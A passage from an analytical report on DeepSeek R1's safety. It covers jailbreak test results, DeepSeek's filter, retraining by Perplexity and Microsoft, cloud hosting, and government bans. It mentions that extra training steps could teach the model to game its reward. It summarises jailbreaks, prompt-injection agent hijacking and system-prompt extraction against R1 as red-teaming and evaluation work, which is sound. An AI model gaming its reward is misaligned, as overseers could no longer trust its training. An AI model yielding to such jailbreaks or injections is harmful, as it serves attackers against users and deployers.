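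Amodei gave no figures, didn't describe the questions and didn't say which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested, so nobody outside the company can check the claim. Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek, and he spent much of the interview arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. He claimed that the model lacked a safeguard, and his caveat was about how much harm it could do. A model that refuses nothing but knows little is less a present danger than a warning about its developer's next model. Most people who repeated the claim would have given a fairer picture by including the caveat.

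University researchers used larger sets of questions and got more mixed results. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), published in February, cites Cisco and Enkrypt as evidence of serious flaws and reports what it describes as the first safety test of R1 in Chinese. Its researchers warn that any choice of questions and grading rules introduces some bias. In March, *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's language models mostly resisted direct requests for harmful content, but that jailbreaks could easily defeat their safeguards. It also found that the models' safety differed considerably between Chinese and English.

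The distilled DeepSeek models that people can run on ordinary machines also had weak safeguards. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with older GPT models. The DeepSeek models complied with 34% to 42% of harmful requests even without a jailbreak, against 20.9% for one version of GPT-4. Larger DeepSeek models were generally easier to jailbreak than smaller ones. Under one jailbreaking method, though, GPT-4 Turbo and one version of GPT-3.5 did worse than the DeepSeek models, with rates of 58% and 63%, while the DeepSeek models' rates rose with size from 37% to 53%.

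### DeepSeek's own results

In September 2025, DeepSeek published its own safety results in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper in the journal *Nature*. Its test was far larger than Cisco's. The company's researchers wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. For the jailbreak test, they randomly combined such questions with templates from a collection of 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o graded each reply as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its grades matched human grades on more than 95% of the replies the researchers checked.

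| Model | Unsafe replies, plain questions | Unsafe replies, with jailbreaks | Refusals, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with DeepSeek's filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
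| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

DeepSeek's figure of 85.9% for R1 alone largely confirms Cisco's finding. It is below Cisco's interval, but Cisco's test was harder because its program searched for a working jailbreak for each request, while DeepSeek picked templates at random. The figure also fits with the 94% that CAISI reported for R1-0528 the same month. R1 scored only slightly worse than GPT-4o on plain questions. The big difference was in its response to jailbreaks, which raised its rate of unsafe replies by 61 percentage points and no other model's by more than 19.

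On its own service, DeepSeek runs a filter around R1 that compares each user's message with a list of keywords. When a message matches, the filter sends the conversation and a written set of safety rules to V3, which checks whether the reply breaks them. The service then retracts any reply that does. With this filter, R1's unsafe rate under jailbreaks fell from 85.9% to 4.3%, lower than that of any American model in the comparison.

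One drawback of the filter was that it led to many refusals. The refusal rate was 87.3% under jailbreaks, and on plain questions it rose from 5.6% to 27.3%. DeepSeek prefers that a model answer a risky question safely, with a warning, but only about 8% of replies to jailbreaks were safe answers with the filter, compared with 12% for the model alone. All the questions in this test concern risky subjects, so the results don't show how often the filter retracts harmless replies.

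DeepSeek notes that its figures for rivals already include any filters their makers use. The fair comparison with o1 or Claude is therefore R1 with its filter, and testing R1 alone makes DeepSeek's service look worse than it is. The same objection applies to Cisco's chart if Cisco tested R1 without the filter. Cisco doesn't say in its post how it reached the model, but a score of 50 out of 50 looks much more like the unfiltered R1. DeepSeek attributes the open models' weakness to the missing filter, but that doesn't explain why R1 did so much worse than Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5 gave unsafe replies to only 29.7% of the jailbreaks, about a third of R1's rate.

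The downloadable version of R1 comes without the filter. Third-party hosts and companies that run the model on their own servers have to build one themselves, as DeepSeek advises. A firm that moved R1 to its own servers to keep its data out of China also gave up the filter that made the difference between 85.9% and 4.3%, while people who used DeepSeek's app kept the filter but sent their chats to China. Most published tests don't distinguish the app from the downloaded model, so a chatbot user who read that R1 "failed every test" would have had little way of knowing that the app had a filter.

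DeepSeek wrote the test questions, chose the templates, designed the filter and decided what counted as safe, and it had an interest in making the filter look good. Nobody has shown that a determined attacker would have only a 4.3% chance of getting past it. The unfiltered figure is more trustworthy because it reflects badly on the company that published it. DeepSeek took some of the comparison scores from a public Stanford leaderboard in April 2025, so the report doesn't show what the company knew when it released R1 in January.

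DeepSeek also reported R1's safety score on HarmBench, the set from which Cisco drew its requests, where a higher score is better. Without the filter, R1 scored 35.0%, compared with 67.0% for V3, 72.7% for GPT-4o and 84.0% for o1. The filter raised R1's score to 89.3%. DeepSeek blames much of the shortfall on copyright, since R1 wrote out song lyrics it should have refused to reproduce. Cisco's test also included copyright violations, so some of its 50 successes may have involved only requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics.

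Grading only R1's final answers, without the reasoning it writes first, raised its HarmBench score from 35.0% to 58.0%. In many cases, then, the harmful text was in the visible reasoning and the answer itself was acceptable. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* also links R1's higher risk to its exposed reasoning. OpenAI doesn't show users o1's full reasoning, so tests can't count it against the model. This explains part of the gap, but attackers can still read R1's reasoning and use what's in it.

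DeepSeek concludes that R1 handles questions about crime exceptionally well, but its figures support this only for the filtered service, where 6.6% of replies were unsafe. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe replies to 28.9% of those questions, more than any other model in the comparison. DeepSeek also tested safety in 50 languages. The unfiltered R1 scored 74.2%, close to GPT-4o's 75.2%, which the company calls a moderate level of safety.

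DeepSeek reports the number 85.9 for three different R1 results, which are easy to confuse in second-hand accounts. Without the filter, it is both R1's unsafe rate under jailbreaks and its average safety score on six public benchmarks. With the filter, it is R1's safety score in 50 languages. A higher number is worse only for the unsafe rate.

### Did cheap training weaken the safeguards?

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cost-efficient training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The methods it listed were reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for good answers), having the model check its own reasoning step by step, and distillation. Many news reports repeated the suggestion. Techzine took it to mean that this training had undermined the safeguards of V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from.

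Testing the suggestion would require a control, ideally two versions of one model that differ only in their training. The six models Cisco tested came from five companies and differed in size, age, data and safety work. Cisco's results also fit the suggestion poorly. The model with the best score, o1-preview, was the only other reasoning model in the test, and Llama 3.1 405B, a very large conventional model from one of the world's richest companies, did almost as badly as R1. Distillation is also an unlikely cause, since Cisco describes it as the way DeepSeek made smaller models from the large one.

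Even the premise that R1 was extraordinarily cheap is doubtful. Cisco quoted a reported training cost of about $6 million, against billions spent by companies like OpenAI. Amodei told Schneider that this was the wrong comparison. He argued that the cost of a given quality of model had been falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek's costs were roughly on that trend. He had a commercial interest in playing down DeepSeek's achievement, but nobody has shown that R1 cost less to train than other models with better safeguards.

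Comparing R1 with V3 is closer to a controlled test, because DeepSeek built both on the same base model. DeepSeek reported unsafe rates under jailbreaks of 36.4% for V3 and 85.9% for R1. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) and *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* also found R1 substantially less safe than V3. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) found R1 slightly safer, with 35 kinds of attack succeeding 34.9% of the time against R1 and 39.1% against the version without reasoning. In that study, an attack counted as a success only when the model complied fully, so a harmful passage in R1's reasoning followed by a half-hearted refusal would probably not have counted. The differences in grading and in the attacks used could each explain some of the disagreement.

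Most of this evidence suggests that something in the step from V3 to R1 weakened the safeguards against jailbreaks, but reasoning or reinforcement learning need not do so. *Weakest Link in the Chain* found reasoning models as a group slightly safer than their counterparts, at 42.5% against 45.5%. In Cisco's 2026 test, the success rate of the longer attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was 45 points lower with its reasoning mode on. Among the rival models in DeepSeek's own table, o1 had the lowest unsafe rate under jailbreaks.

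DeepSeek's description of its training suggests a simpler explanation, that R1's safety training came late and was brief. In the first stages, the company rewarded the model for correct answers, proper format and consistent language. It added rewards for being helpful and harmless only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, because it found that more such steps could teach the model to game the reward. DeepSeek did train the component that scored harmlessness on 106,000 prompts with labelled replies, but its account doesn't mention training R1 specifically to withstand jailbreaks.

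*RealSafe-R1* (2025) supports this explanation. It retrained versions of R1 to refuse harmful requests and reports that they kept their ability to reason. If more safety training fixes much of the problem without weakening the model's reasoning, cheap reasoning training didn't make the problem inevitable. DeepSeek could have done more safety training but didn't, at least before January 2025. The paper also shows how broadly some researchers define harm. It counts as a failure a reply in which a version of R1 listed historical and current methods of execution, information that any encyclopedia would include.

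DJ Sampath, a Cisco vice-president, told Wired that DeepSeek had perhaps not invested in thinking about which safeguards to put inside the model, according to TweakTown. This explanation, which concerns DeepSeek's priorities, fits the evidence better than the idea that cheap methods damaged safeguards that would otherwise have worked. Tests of the model cannot show whether those priorities came from a small budget, a rush to release or a lack of interest.

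### The open database and the iPhone app

In the same two weeks, researchers found faults in DeepSeek's servers and app. The open database that Wiz reported on 29 January held unencrypted data, and Wiz, quoted by Tangermann, described a system "without any authentication or defense mechanism to the outside world". The model was not involved, although TechRadar wrote that "the model" had suffered a security breach. People who ran the weights elsewhere had no chats in that database. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz contacted the company.

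A week later the mobile security firm NowSecure published its findings on DeepSeek's iPhone app, and Krebs on Security reported on them. The app sent some data without encryption and switched off a protection in Apple's system that normally requires encrypted connections. It encrypted other data with an outdated method, using a key written into the app that anyone could find by taking the app apart. People on the same wireless network could therefore have read or altered some of what the app sent. NowSecure advised organisations to remove the app from their employees' phones.

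DeepSeek could repair faults like these quickly because it controlled the servers and could update the app. Researchers also found a way to extract the chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions that shape its replies, and DeepSeek patched the flaw after they notified it, according to SecurityWeek. The company had no such control over R1 weights people had already downloaded. It released a better version in May 2025 but couldn't make anyone stop using the old one.

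## Cloud companies and developers that ran the model themselves

Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Perplexity began to offer R1 in the last week of January 2025, on servers that DeepSeek didn't control. They had the staff to test the model before they sold it, and most of their customers were developers, who are more likely than app users to read a security report.

### Launch dates

The American AI search company Perplexity was first. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, announced on 27 January that subscribers could use R1, in a post that Benzinga's Korean edition reproduced. Microsoft added R1 to Azure's catalogue of more than 1,800 models and to GitHub, its code-sharing site, on 29 January, according to China Daily (2025). Amazon's cloud division, AWS, began offering R1 on 30 January, according to its *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock*. The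 chipmaker Nvidia added R1 to its website for developers by 31 January, when TechPowerUp's *DeepSeek-R1 Goes Live on NVIDIA NIM* (2025) carried the announcement.

Cisco published its jailbreak test on 31 January. Three of the four companies were already offering R1 by then, and Nvidia launched it that day at the latest, so none of them could have considered Cisco's score when deciding to offer the model. They also had little time to run their own tests, since Microsoft launched R1 nine days after DeepSeek released it, and Amazon after ten.

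Microsoft and Amazon kept offering R1 after the test results were public. Microsoft later added the May 2025 update, R1-0528. By 10 March Amazon had added a version that it ran entirely itself, so customers no longer had to manage any servers, and it reported that thousands of customers had deployed R1 since January. Amazon's documentation page *DeepSeek-R1* gives 30 March 2027 as the model's retirement date.

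### What the companies told customers

Microsoft claimed in *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* that R1 had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations". Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. Microsoft didn't publish the results, so customers couldn't tell whether its testers had found the weaknesses that Cisco found. Foley (2025) reports in *Microsoft makes DeepSeek R1 model available via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* that the company described the red teaming as automated, which would explain how it fitted into nine days.

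Azure also checks users' messages and R1's replies for harmful content, using programs separate from the model. This filter is on by default, but customers can opt out.

Amazon left filtering to its customers. Its launch guide, which HKU SPACE AI Hub's *DeepSeek-R1 model now available in Amazon Bedrock Marketplace and Amazon SageMaker JumpStart* (2025) reposted, recommended guardrails because R1 was "an emerging model". At first, a customer's own software had to send R1's text to the guardrails through a separate interface. In March Amazon "strongly" recommended guardrails, but customers still had to create them and choose the settings. A developer who kept the default settings would therefore get filtered output from Microsoft but not from Amazon.

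Nvidia's announcement, *DeepSeek-R1 Now Live With NVIDIA NIM*, by Pounds, is mostly about speed. One server with eight Nvidia chips could produce up to 3,872 tokens a second. Pounds recommended that companies run R1 on machines of their choice for security and data privacy, but didn't mention safety tests, filters or retraining.

Some Perplexity users accused the company of exposing their data to the Chinese government and serving censored results, according to Search Engine Journal. Srinivas replied that the company ran R1 only in American and European data centres and that "None of your data goes to China". He also posted a screenshot of an uncensored answer. Jailbreaks did not come up in the exchange.

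On 18 February, Perplexity released a retrained version called R1 1776, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity's staff identified about 300 subjects that China censors, collected 40,000 user prompts about them in many languages, and trained the model to answer such questions factually. Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports tests for evasive answers, using more than 1,000 sensitive questions, and for reasoning ability, but no test of whether the model would help with a crime.

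The Decoder reported that Srinivas credited R1 with letting Perplexity sell its research tool at "10-100x lower pricing" than competitors. OpenAI was charging $200 a month for 100 queries at the time.

### Why Microsoft sold R1 but banned the app

On 8 May 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate's commerce committee that Microsoft doesn't allow its employees to use DeepSeek's app. Alper, reporting for Reuters, gives his reasons as "data going back to China" and answers that resemble Chinese propaganda. Microsoft kept the app out of its app store for the same reasons. By the time of the hearing, Microsoft had been selling access to DeepSeek's R1 model for more than three months.

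The worry about data explains both decisions. An employee who pastes a contract into DeepSeek's app sends it to servers in China, while a customer who gives the same contract to R1 on Azure sends it to Microsoft. Microsoft made this distinction in a guide of 13 February (Microsoft, 2025), which offered tools to protect software that customers built on R1, and other tools to detect the DeepSeek app on a company's network, block it, or stop staff from pasting sensitive text into it. Microsoft therefore earned money both from the model and from products that could block the app. In the guide, Microsoft repeated the claim about rigorous red teaming and didn't mention Cisco's result from two weeks earlier.

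Hosting R1 on Azure does less to address Smith's worry about propaganda, because the way R1 answers questions about Chinese politics comes from its weights, and Azure runs the same weights. Smith told the senators that Microsoft had been able to change the code in the model "to remove the harmful side effects", according to Entrepreneur's *Microsoft Employees Are Banned From Using This Popular AI App*. Microsoft didn't disclose what it had changed, People Matters' *Microsoft employees are banned from using DeepSeek* noted. He may have meant MAI-DS-R1, a version that Microsoft retrained, since changing how the model answers such questions takes retraining. But Azure lists MAI-DS-R1 as a separate product, and its description of how plain R1 was made covers only DeepSeek's training. Customers who picked plain R1 apparently got DeepSeek's weights with Microsoft's filter added.

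Microsoft's ban on staff use does little about jailbreaks, because few employees are likely to ask a chatbot for ransomware. Selling R1 to outside developers carries more risk, because they build products for the public and some users will try to misuse them. Microsoft addressed this risk with the filter and a warning.

On the *DeepSeek-R1* page of its Azure catalogue, Microsoft warns that it and outside researchers found R1 "less aligned than other models", with a higher risk of harmful output and lower scores on jailbreak tests. It advises customers to use the filter, run their own tests and consider hiding R1's reasoning, which may be more harmful than the final answer. The page's entry for safety evaluations is blank, although Microsoft had announced such evaluations in January. Microsoft last updated the page in December 2025, so the earliest buyers may never have seen the warning. The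 catalogue page for the updated model, *DeepSeek R1 0528*, carries the same warning.

The word "despite" only partly describes Microsoft's adoption of the model. The company accepted the published findings and kept selling the model, but it also acted on them by giving customers a filter by default and telling them why they needed it.

### What changes when the model moves

In early 2025, DeepSeek's iPhone app sent some data without encryption. A law firm that replaces the app with its own tool, built on R1 at an American host, avoids this flaw because the tool doesn't contain the app's code. Amazon, one such host, encrypts the connection by default.

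DeepSeek's own service sends users' questions to servers in China. Amazon runs its managed version of R1 in three American regions, so China would have to order an American company to hand over the data.

Most services keep logs of what users type, and Wiz found a database containing DeepSeek's logs open to the internet. Amazon promises not to share customers' inputs or the model's outputs with any model developer, but a cloud company or a firm that runs the model itself may still keep its own logs and can be just as careless. Microsoft's February guide used the example of an R1 system on an Azure machine that was exposed to the internet, a similar mistake.

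Once a question reaches the model, the model's location does not change its behaviour, because the weights are the same in Virginia as in Hangzhou. A jailbreak that works on the unfiltered model in one place also works in the other. Hidden instructions in an email can hijack it just as easily, and it still repeats the Chinese Communist Party's line where it was trained to.

A firm that runs the model itself also gives up the filter on DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek's safety report for *DeepSeek-R1* includes the full instructions that its V3 model follows when it reviews a suspicious reply. A host outside China would presumably drop one of the 11 rules, which forbids advice on getting round network restrictions. Hosts could adapt the rules for their own filters, but DeepSeek published them months after the big hosts had launched, and without the list of keywords used to select conversations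 for review.

Public warnings seldom distinguished faults in DeepSeek's models, which remained wherever the models ran, from faults in the company's own service. In the U.S. Senate's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on Deepseek Opensource model* (2025), senators complained that R1 would write a social media campaign encouraging self-harm among teenage girls and give instructions for a bioweapon attack, then turned directly to DeepSeek's unsecured database. Using R1 through another host would have avoided only the database problem.

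### How well filters and retraining repaired R1

The security firm PointGuard AI tested R1 on Azure with Microsoft's filter switched off and then on. PointGuard AI's *Azure Guardrails for DeepSeek R1* gives the share of tests that the model failed:

| Kind of test | Failures without filter | Failures with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 37.6% | 5.0% |
| Toxic replies | 14.8% | 4.0% |
| Leaks of training data | 32.7% | 10.0% |
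| False statements | 50.4% | 0% |
| Prompt injection | 57.1% | 40.0% |
| Writing malware | 96.7% | 93.8% |
| Writing viruses | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Unsafe software recommendations | 5.8% | 6.9% |

The filter stopped most jailbreaks but had almost no effect on malicious code. Such filters mainly detect hateful, violent or sexual text, which a working virus may not contain. The filter also stopped less than a third of the prompt injections, a category that includes agent hijacking, so it protected customers who connected R1 to company tools much less than those who only offered a chatbot.

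The jailbreaks in this test must have been easy, because R1 without its filter failed 37.6% of them, against 100% in Cisco's test and 85.9% in DeepSeek's own. A filter that stops easy attacks may not stop hard ones. The 0% for false statements is also hard to believe, because a content filter has no obvious way to tell a true sentence from a false one. PointGuard doesn't report how many tests it ran, so it's unclear whether the small differences are real. PointGuard, which sells competing security products, concluded that companies shouldn't use R1 on Azure for anything important, with or without the filter.

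Microsoft made MAI-DS-R1 by changing R1's weights through further training on about 110,000 safety examples from a public collection and about 350,000 examples in many languages on subjects where R1 was biased. R1 itself wrote the answers for this training. In *MAI-DS-R1*, Microsoft compares the new model with the original R1 and with Perplexity's R1 1776 on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, the set Cisco drew on, and on 3,300 prompts about subjects that R1 tends to block.

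| Share of requests answered | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful requests | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Copyright | 75.0% | 78.7% | 26.3% |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 35.7% | 42.9% | 14.3% |
| Cybercrime | 51.9% | 50.0% | 38.5% |
| Blocked political and other subjects | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Lower numbers are better in every row except the last. Microsoft's retraining cut the number of harmful answers from 141 to 67 out of 320 requests. More than half of that gain came from copyright, where the rates imply a drop from 60 answered requests to 21 out of 80. Without the copyright requests, the rate of harmful answers fell from about 34% to 19%. Among the larger categories, cybercrime improved least, and it was also where Microsoft's filter made the least difference in PointGuard's test.

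Perplexity's version answered 154 harmful requests and plain R1 answered 141, a difference small enough to be chance. Perplexity's training removed nearly all the censorship but did not make the model refuse more harmful requests. This is unsurprising, because the training examples were about political subjects. A customer who heard that an American company had "fixed" R1 could easily have assumed that it was also safer.

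Microsoft's description of this test doesn't mention jailbreak techniques, so the requests were probably plain ones. DeepSeek's own HarmBench results support this: grading only the final answers, it scored R1 at 58% safe, or 42% unsafe, which is close to Microsoft's 44.1%. The halving therefore shows that MAI-DS-R1 refuses direct harmful requests more often. Microsoft cautions that the model may still be vulnerable to adversarial prompts and that R1's earlier security limitations remain. Microsoft didn't report a hijacking test.

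The retraining reduced the model's ability little, if at all. All three models solved 73% of a hard set of competition mathematics problems, and MAI-DS-R1 did better than R1 on one programming test and about the same on most others. This agrees with the *RealSafe-R1* study. Microsoft also released the weights for free. Neither Microsoft nor PointGuard published a test of the retrained model behind the filter, the combination a careful customer would choose.

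### Growth on other hosts

Zhou and colleagues reported that use of R1 and V3 on third-party hosts had risen nearly twentyfold by July 2025, a figure that comes from OpenRouter's data. In the same data, DeepSeek's own share of the tokens fell every month. The rise started from a very low base, since R1 was brand new and V3 less than a month old, and the figure excludes customers who bought directly from Azure or Amazon.

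Some of these customers had to choose between a lower price and a faster response. Zhou and colleagues combined input and output prices by assuming that a customer sends three tokens for each one received. On that basis, DeepSeek's list prices come to about $0.96 per million tokens and Azure's to about $2.40, or 2.5 times as much. Azure's customers waited 25 seconds less and still paid less than a quarter of what OpenAI had charged for o1 when R1 came out. These are the prices that hosts advertised in May 2025, and they don't show how many people bought at each one. By July nearly all hosts of R1-0528 began to answer within five seconds, which made DeepSeek's slow service even less attractive.

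Zhou and colleagues attribute the shift to the slow speed and small context window of DeepSeek's service. Developers who wanted to keep data out of China would have made the same move, because the faster hosts were often also outside China. Token counts could help separate the two motives if they included the share of R1 traffic that went to slow hosts outside China, where customers gained privacy but no speed. Jailbreak findings probably don't explain the shift, because most hosts served the same weights, often with less filtering than DeepSeek's own service.

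Developers also built new models from DeepSeek's. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) reports that by January 2026 R1 was the most liked model ever on Hugging Face, and that companies that had relied on closed models were using it in their products. Hugging Face listed 285 models that developers had fine-tuned (trained further) from R1 at the time it recorded 57,030 downloads of R1 1776 in one month. Some derivatives do not mention DeepSeek in their names. In November 2025 the American startup Deep Cogito released Cogito v2.1, a fine-tuned version of V3 that Hugging Face calls the leading US open-weight model at the time. Its users may not know that it depends on DeepSeek's training, including any weaknesses that fine-tuning did not remove.

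Hugging Face reports heavy adoption of DeepSeek's models in Southeast Asia and Africa, where businesses valued the low cost, open weights and support for many languages. Western organisations often looked for non-Chinese models for commercial use. Hugging Face links adoption to geopolitics and doesn't mention safety tests, but it benefits when people use open models, so it has little reason to dwell on their faults.

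Few people seem to have used Microsoft's safer version of R1, though it was free, reasoned as well as the original and refused far more harmful requests. Its *MAI-DS-R1* page on Hugging Face showed 284 downloads in a month, compared with 57,030 for Perplexity's version. The gap may be smaller than this suggests, because the two counts may come from different months and interest in any R1 derivative fell as newer models appeared. No company on Hugging Face's list of hosts offered MAI-DS-R1, and four users had asked for one. No host on OpenRouter has served it since 12 December 2025, according to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*. Some Azure customers may have used it there without appearing in these figures.

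## Government bans, January 2025 to October 2026

The US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek's model on 24 January 2025, four days after R1 came out. By October 2026, restrictions ranged from one covering the Texas state government to one covering all US federal civilian agencies. Officials mostly justified the restrictions by saying that DeepSeek sends users' text to China, where the state could read it. They did not give a jailbreak test as grounds for any of the orders in the table.

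Most of the bans are device bans, which forbid government staff to use a product on official equipment but don't restrict the public. The privacy regulators in Italy and South Korea went further and got the app removed from app stores, in South Korea for about ten weeks.

| Date | Who acted | What they restricted | To whom it applied | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2025 | US Navy | Any use of DeepSeek's model | Navy personnel | Security and ethical concerns about its origin and use |
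| 30 January 2025 | Italy's data protection authority | Processing the data of people in Italy | DeepSeek | Insufficient answers about personal data |
| 31 January 2025 | Taiwan's digital ministry | Use of DeepSeek's service | Public agencies and critical infrastructure | Data crossing the border and possible leaks |
| 31 January 2025 | Texas | The app on state devices | State employees | Data harvesting by the Chinese Communist Party |
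| 4 February 2025 | Australia's Home Affairs department | DeepSeek's products, apps and web services on government systems | Federal departments and agencies | Unacceptable security risk |
| Early February 2025 | South Korean ministries, including defence, foreign affairs and trade | Access from work computers | Their own staff | Doubts about DeepSeek's handling of data |
| 10 February 2025 | New York | The app on state devices and networks | State employees | Foreign surveillance, censorship and data harvesting |
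| 11 February 2025 | Virginia | The app on state devices and wireless networks | State employees, contractors and anyone on those networks | Threat to the state's security |
| 15 February 2025 | South Korea's privacy regulator, with DeepSeek's agreement | New downloads of the app | The public | Shortcomings under Korean privacy law |
| 27 June 2025 | Berlin's data protection commissioner | The app in German app stores (a request) | Apple and Google | Unlawful transfer of data to China |
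| 9 July 2025 | Czech government | DeepSeek's products in state administration | Public bodies | Possible access to data by the Chinese state |
| 24 July 2026 | US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Buying or keeping DeepSeek's products, and others' products built on them | Federal civilian agencies | Servers in China, data collection, possible malware, flaws in the iPhone app |

### Italy and the first device bans

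On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Some reports date the ban to 28 January, when the Garante asked DeepSeek which personal data it collected, from where, for what purpose, on what legal basis, and whether it stored them in China. It gave the company 20 days to reply. DeepSeek answered at once that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante called this completely insufficient and issued the order. The app had disappeared from the Italian app stores before then.

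DeepSeek's refusal to answer the Garante's question probably mattered as much as how it handled Italian users' data, which the Garante hadn't yet established. Any foreign company with customers in Europe has to answer that question, but DeepSeek denied that it applied to them.

Taiwan's digital ministry told public agencies on 31 January 2025 not to use DeepSeek, and the premier confirmed the ban on 3 February. Texas banned DeepSeek from government devices on 31 January, and New York and Virginia followed in February. Virginia's executive order is the broadest of the three states'. According to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), it covers employees, contractors using state equipment, and anyone connected to a state wireless network, so a student on a public university's Wi-Fi could fall under it. Lawmakers in Georgia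 and Kansas introduced bills that would cover DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models.

Australia's direction is the hardest to interpret. The head of the Home Affairs department, Stephanie Foster, found that DeepSeek's products posed "an unacceptable level of security risk" to the government. She didn't mention jailbreaks in that finding, though some later accounts list them among the grounds. She reached it after a threat and risk analysis that the department hasn't published. The analysts may well have read Cisco's test, which Cisco had released four days before her finding. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the decision was about risk, not the product's country of origin.

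In an advisory dated 29 January, India's finance ministry told staff to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices because they could expose confidential documents. Most other governments treated this risk as serious only when the company was Chinese, and based their argument on what the Chinese state could do with the text officials entered.

### South Korea

South Korea is the only country with figures on use of the app before, during and after a restriction, though the figures have gaps. About 1.2 million people used DeepSeek there in the fourth week of January 2025. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, sent DeepSeek questions on 31 January. In the first week of February, the ministries of defence, foreign affairs and trade blocked the service on internet-connected work computers, and other agencies did the same.

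Use was falling before any of these blocks. The Korean tracking service Mobile Index counted about 190,000 daily users on 28 January and fewer than 80,000 within about a week. News coverage of the privacy questions may have put some people off, but such a fast drop is also consistent with many people trying the app once or twice out of curiosity. The ministries' blocks can't have caused the drop, since they came at the end of it and affected only the ministries' own staff.

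On the evening of 15 February, DeepSeek withdrew the app from South Korean stores on the commission's recommendation. The company had appointed a local representative and admitted that it had given too little attention to Korean privacy law. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use the website, though the commission advised users not to enter personal information.

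The commission reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent. It found that DeepSeek had also sent the text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and Doubao. DeepSeek told the commission that it used Volcano Engine to improve security and the app's design, and that it had stopped sending the prompts on 10 April. The commission recommended that DeepSeek have the transferred prompts deleted. On 28 April DeepSeek's app returned to stores with a revised privacy policy for Korean users.

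By late 2025 almost nobody in South Korea used DeepSeek, according to the Microsoft estimates described earlier. The suspension could have contributed, because for ten weeks DeepSeek couldn't replace the users that any app constantly loses. Its monthly users worldwide kept rising during the same period, so South Korea's decline had some local cause. That could be the halt in downloads, the bad publicity about privacy, or the rapid growth of ChatGPT. Weekly figures for the months after 28 April would help to separate these causes. A recovery once the app returned would point to the halt, and a continued decline to the other two.

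The South Korean case also shows that a regulator can get DeepSeek to change its practices. Within ten weeks the company stopped a data transfer, rewrote its policy and accepted that South Korean law applied to it. In Italy, where it denied that the local law applied, it lost its place in the app stores.

### Germany and the Czech Republic

In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to meet the European rules on sending data abroad or withdraw its app from Germany. The company did neither, and in June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. Her report was not binding, because the law requires platforms to examine such reports but lets them decide what to do. Both companies kept the app.

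The Czech ban followed a warning from the national cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, that DeepSeek has to cooperate with the Chinese authorities and that its service protects data poorly. The warning covers the company's apps, websites and API, but not its open models if an organisation runs them locally, without contact with DeepSeek's servers, and experts can inspect the code. A Czech ministry can therefore run R1 on its own machines, where the agency's objections about data transfer don't apply.

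### The US Homeland Security order

The US government, by contrast, banned both the models and the service in 2026. The ban rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), a council of officials reviews public and secret information about a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for the military and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies. No official had used this power before September 2025.

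Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order against DeepSeek in July 2026, but it did not become public until 19 October. The Federal Register, the government's official gazette, printed the notice the next day. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the order's printed release date as 24 July. *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, also dates it to late July. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates Mullin's letter to 26 June, but the July date has better support.

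The order requires agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to take them off lists of approved products. Agencies must also remove what they already have, including "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order does not cover national security systems or systems for the most secret intelligence, most of which the 2018 law puts under other officials. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, notes that Congress had already passed a law against using DeepSeek on intelligence agencies' national security systems in December 2025.

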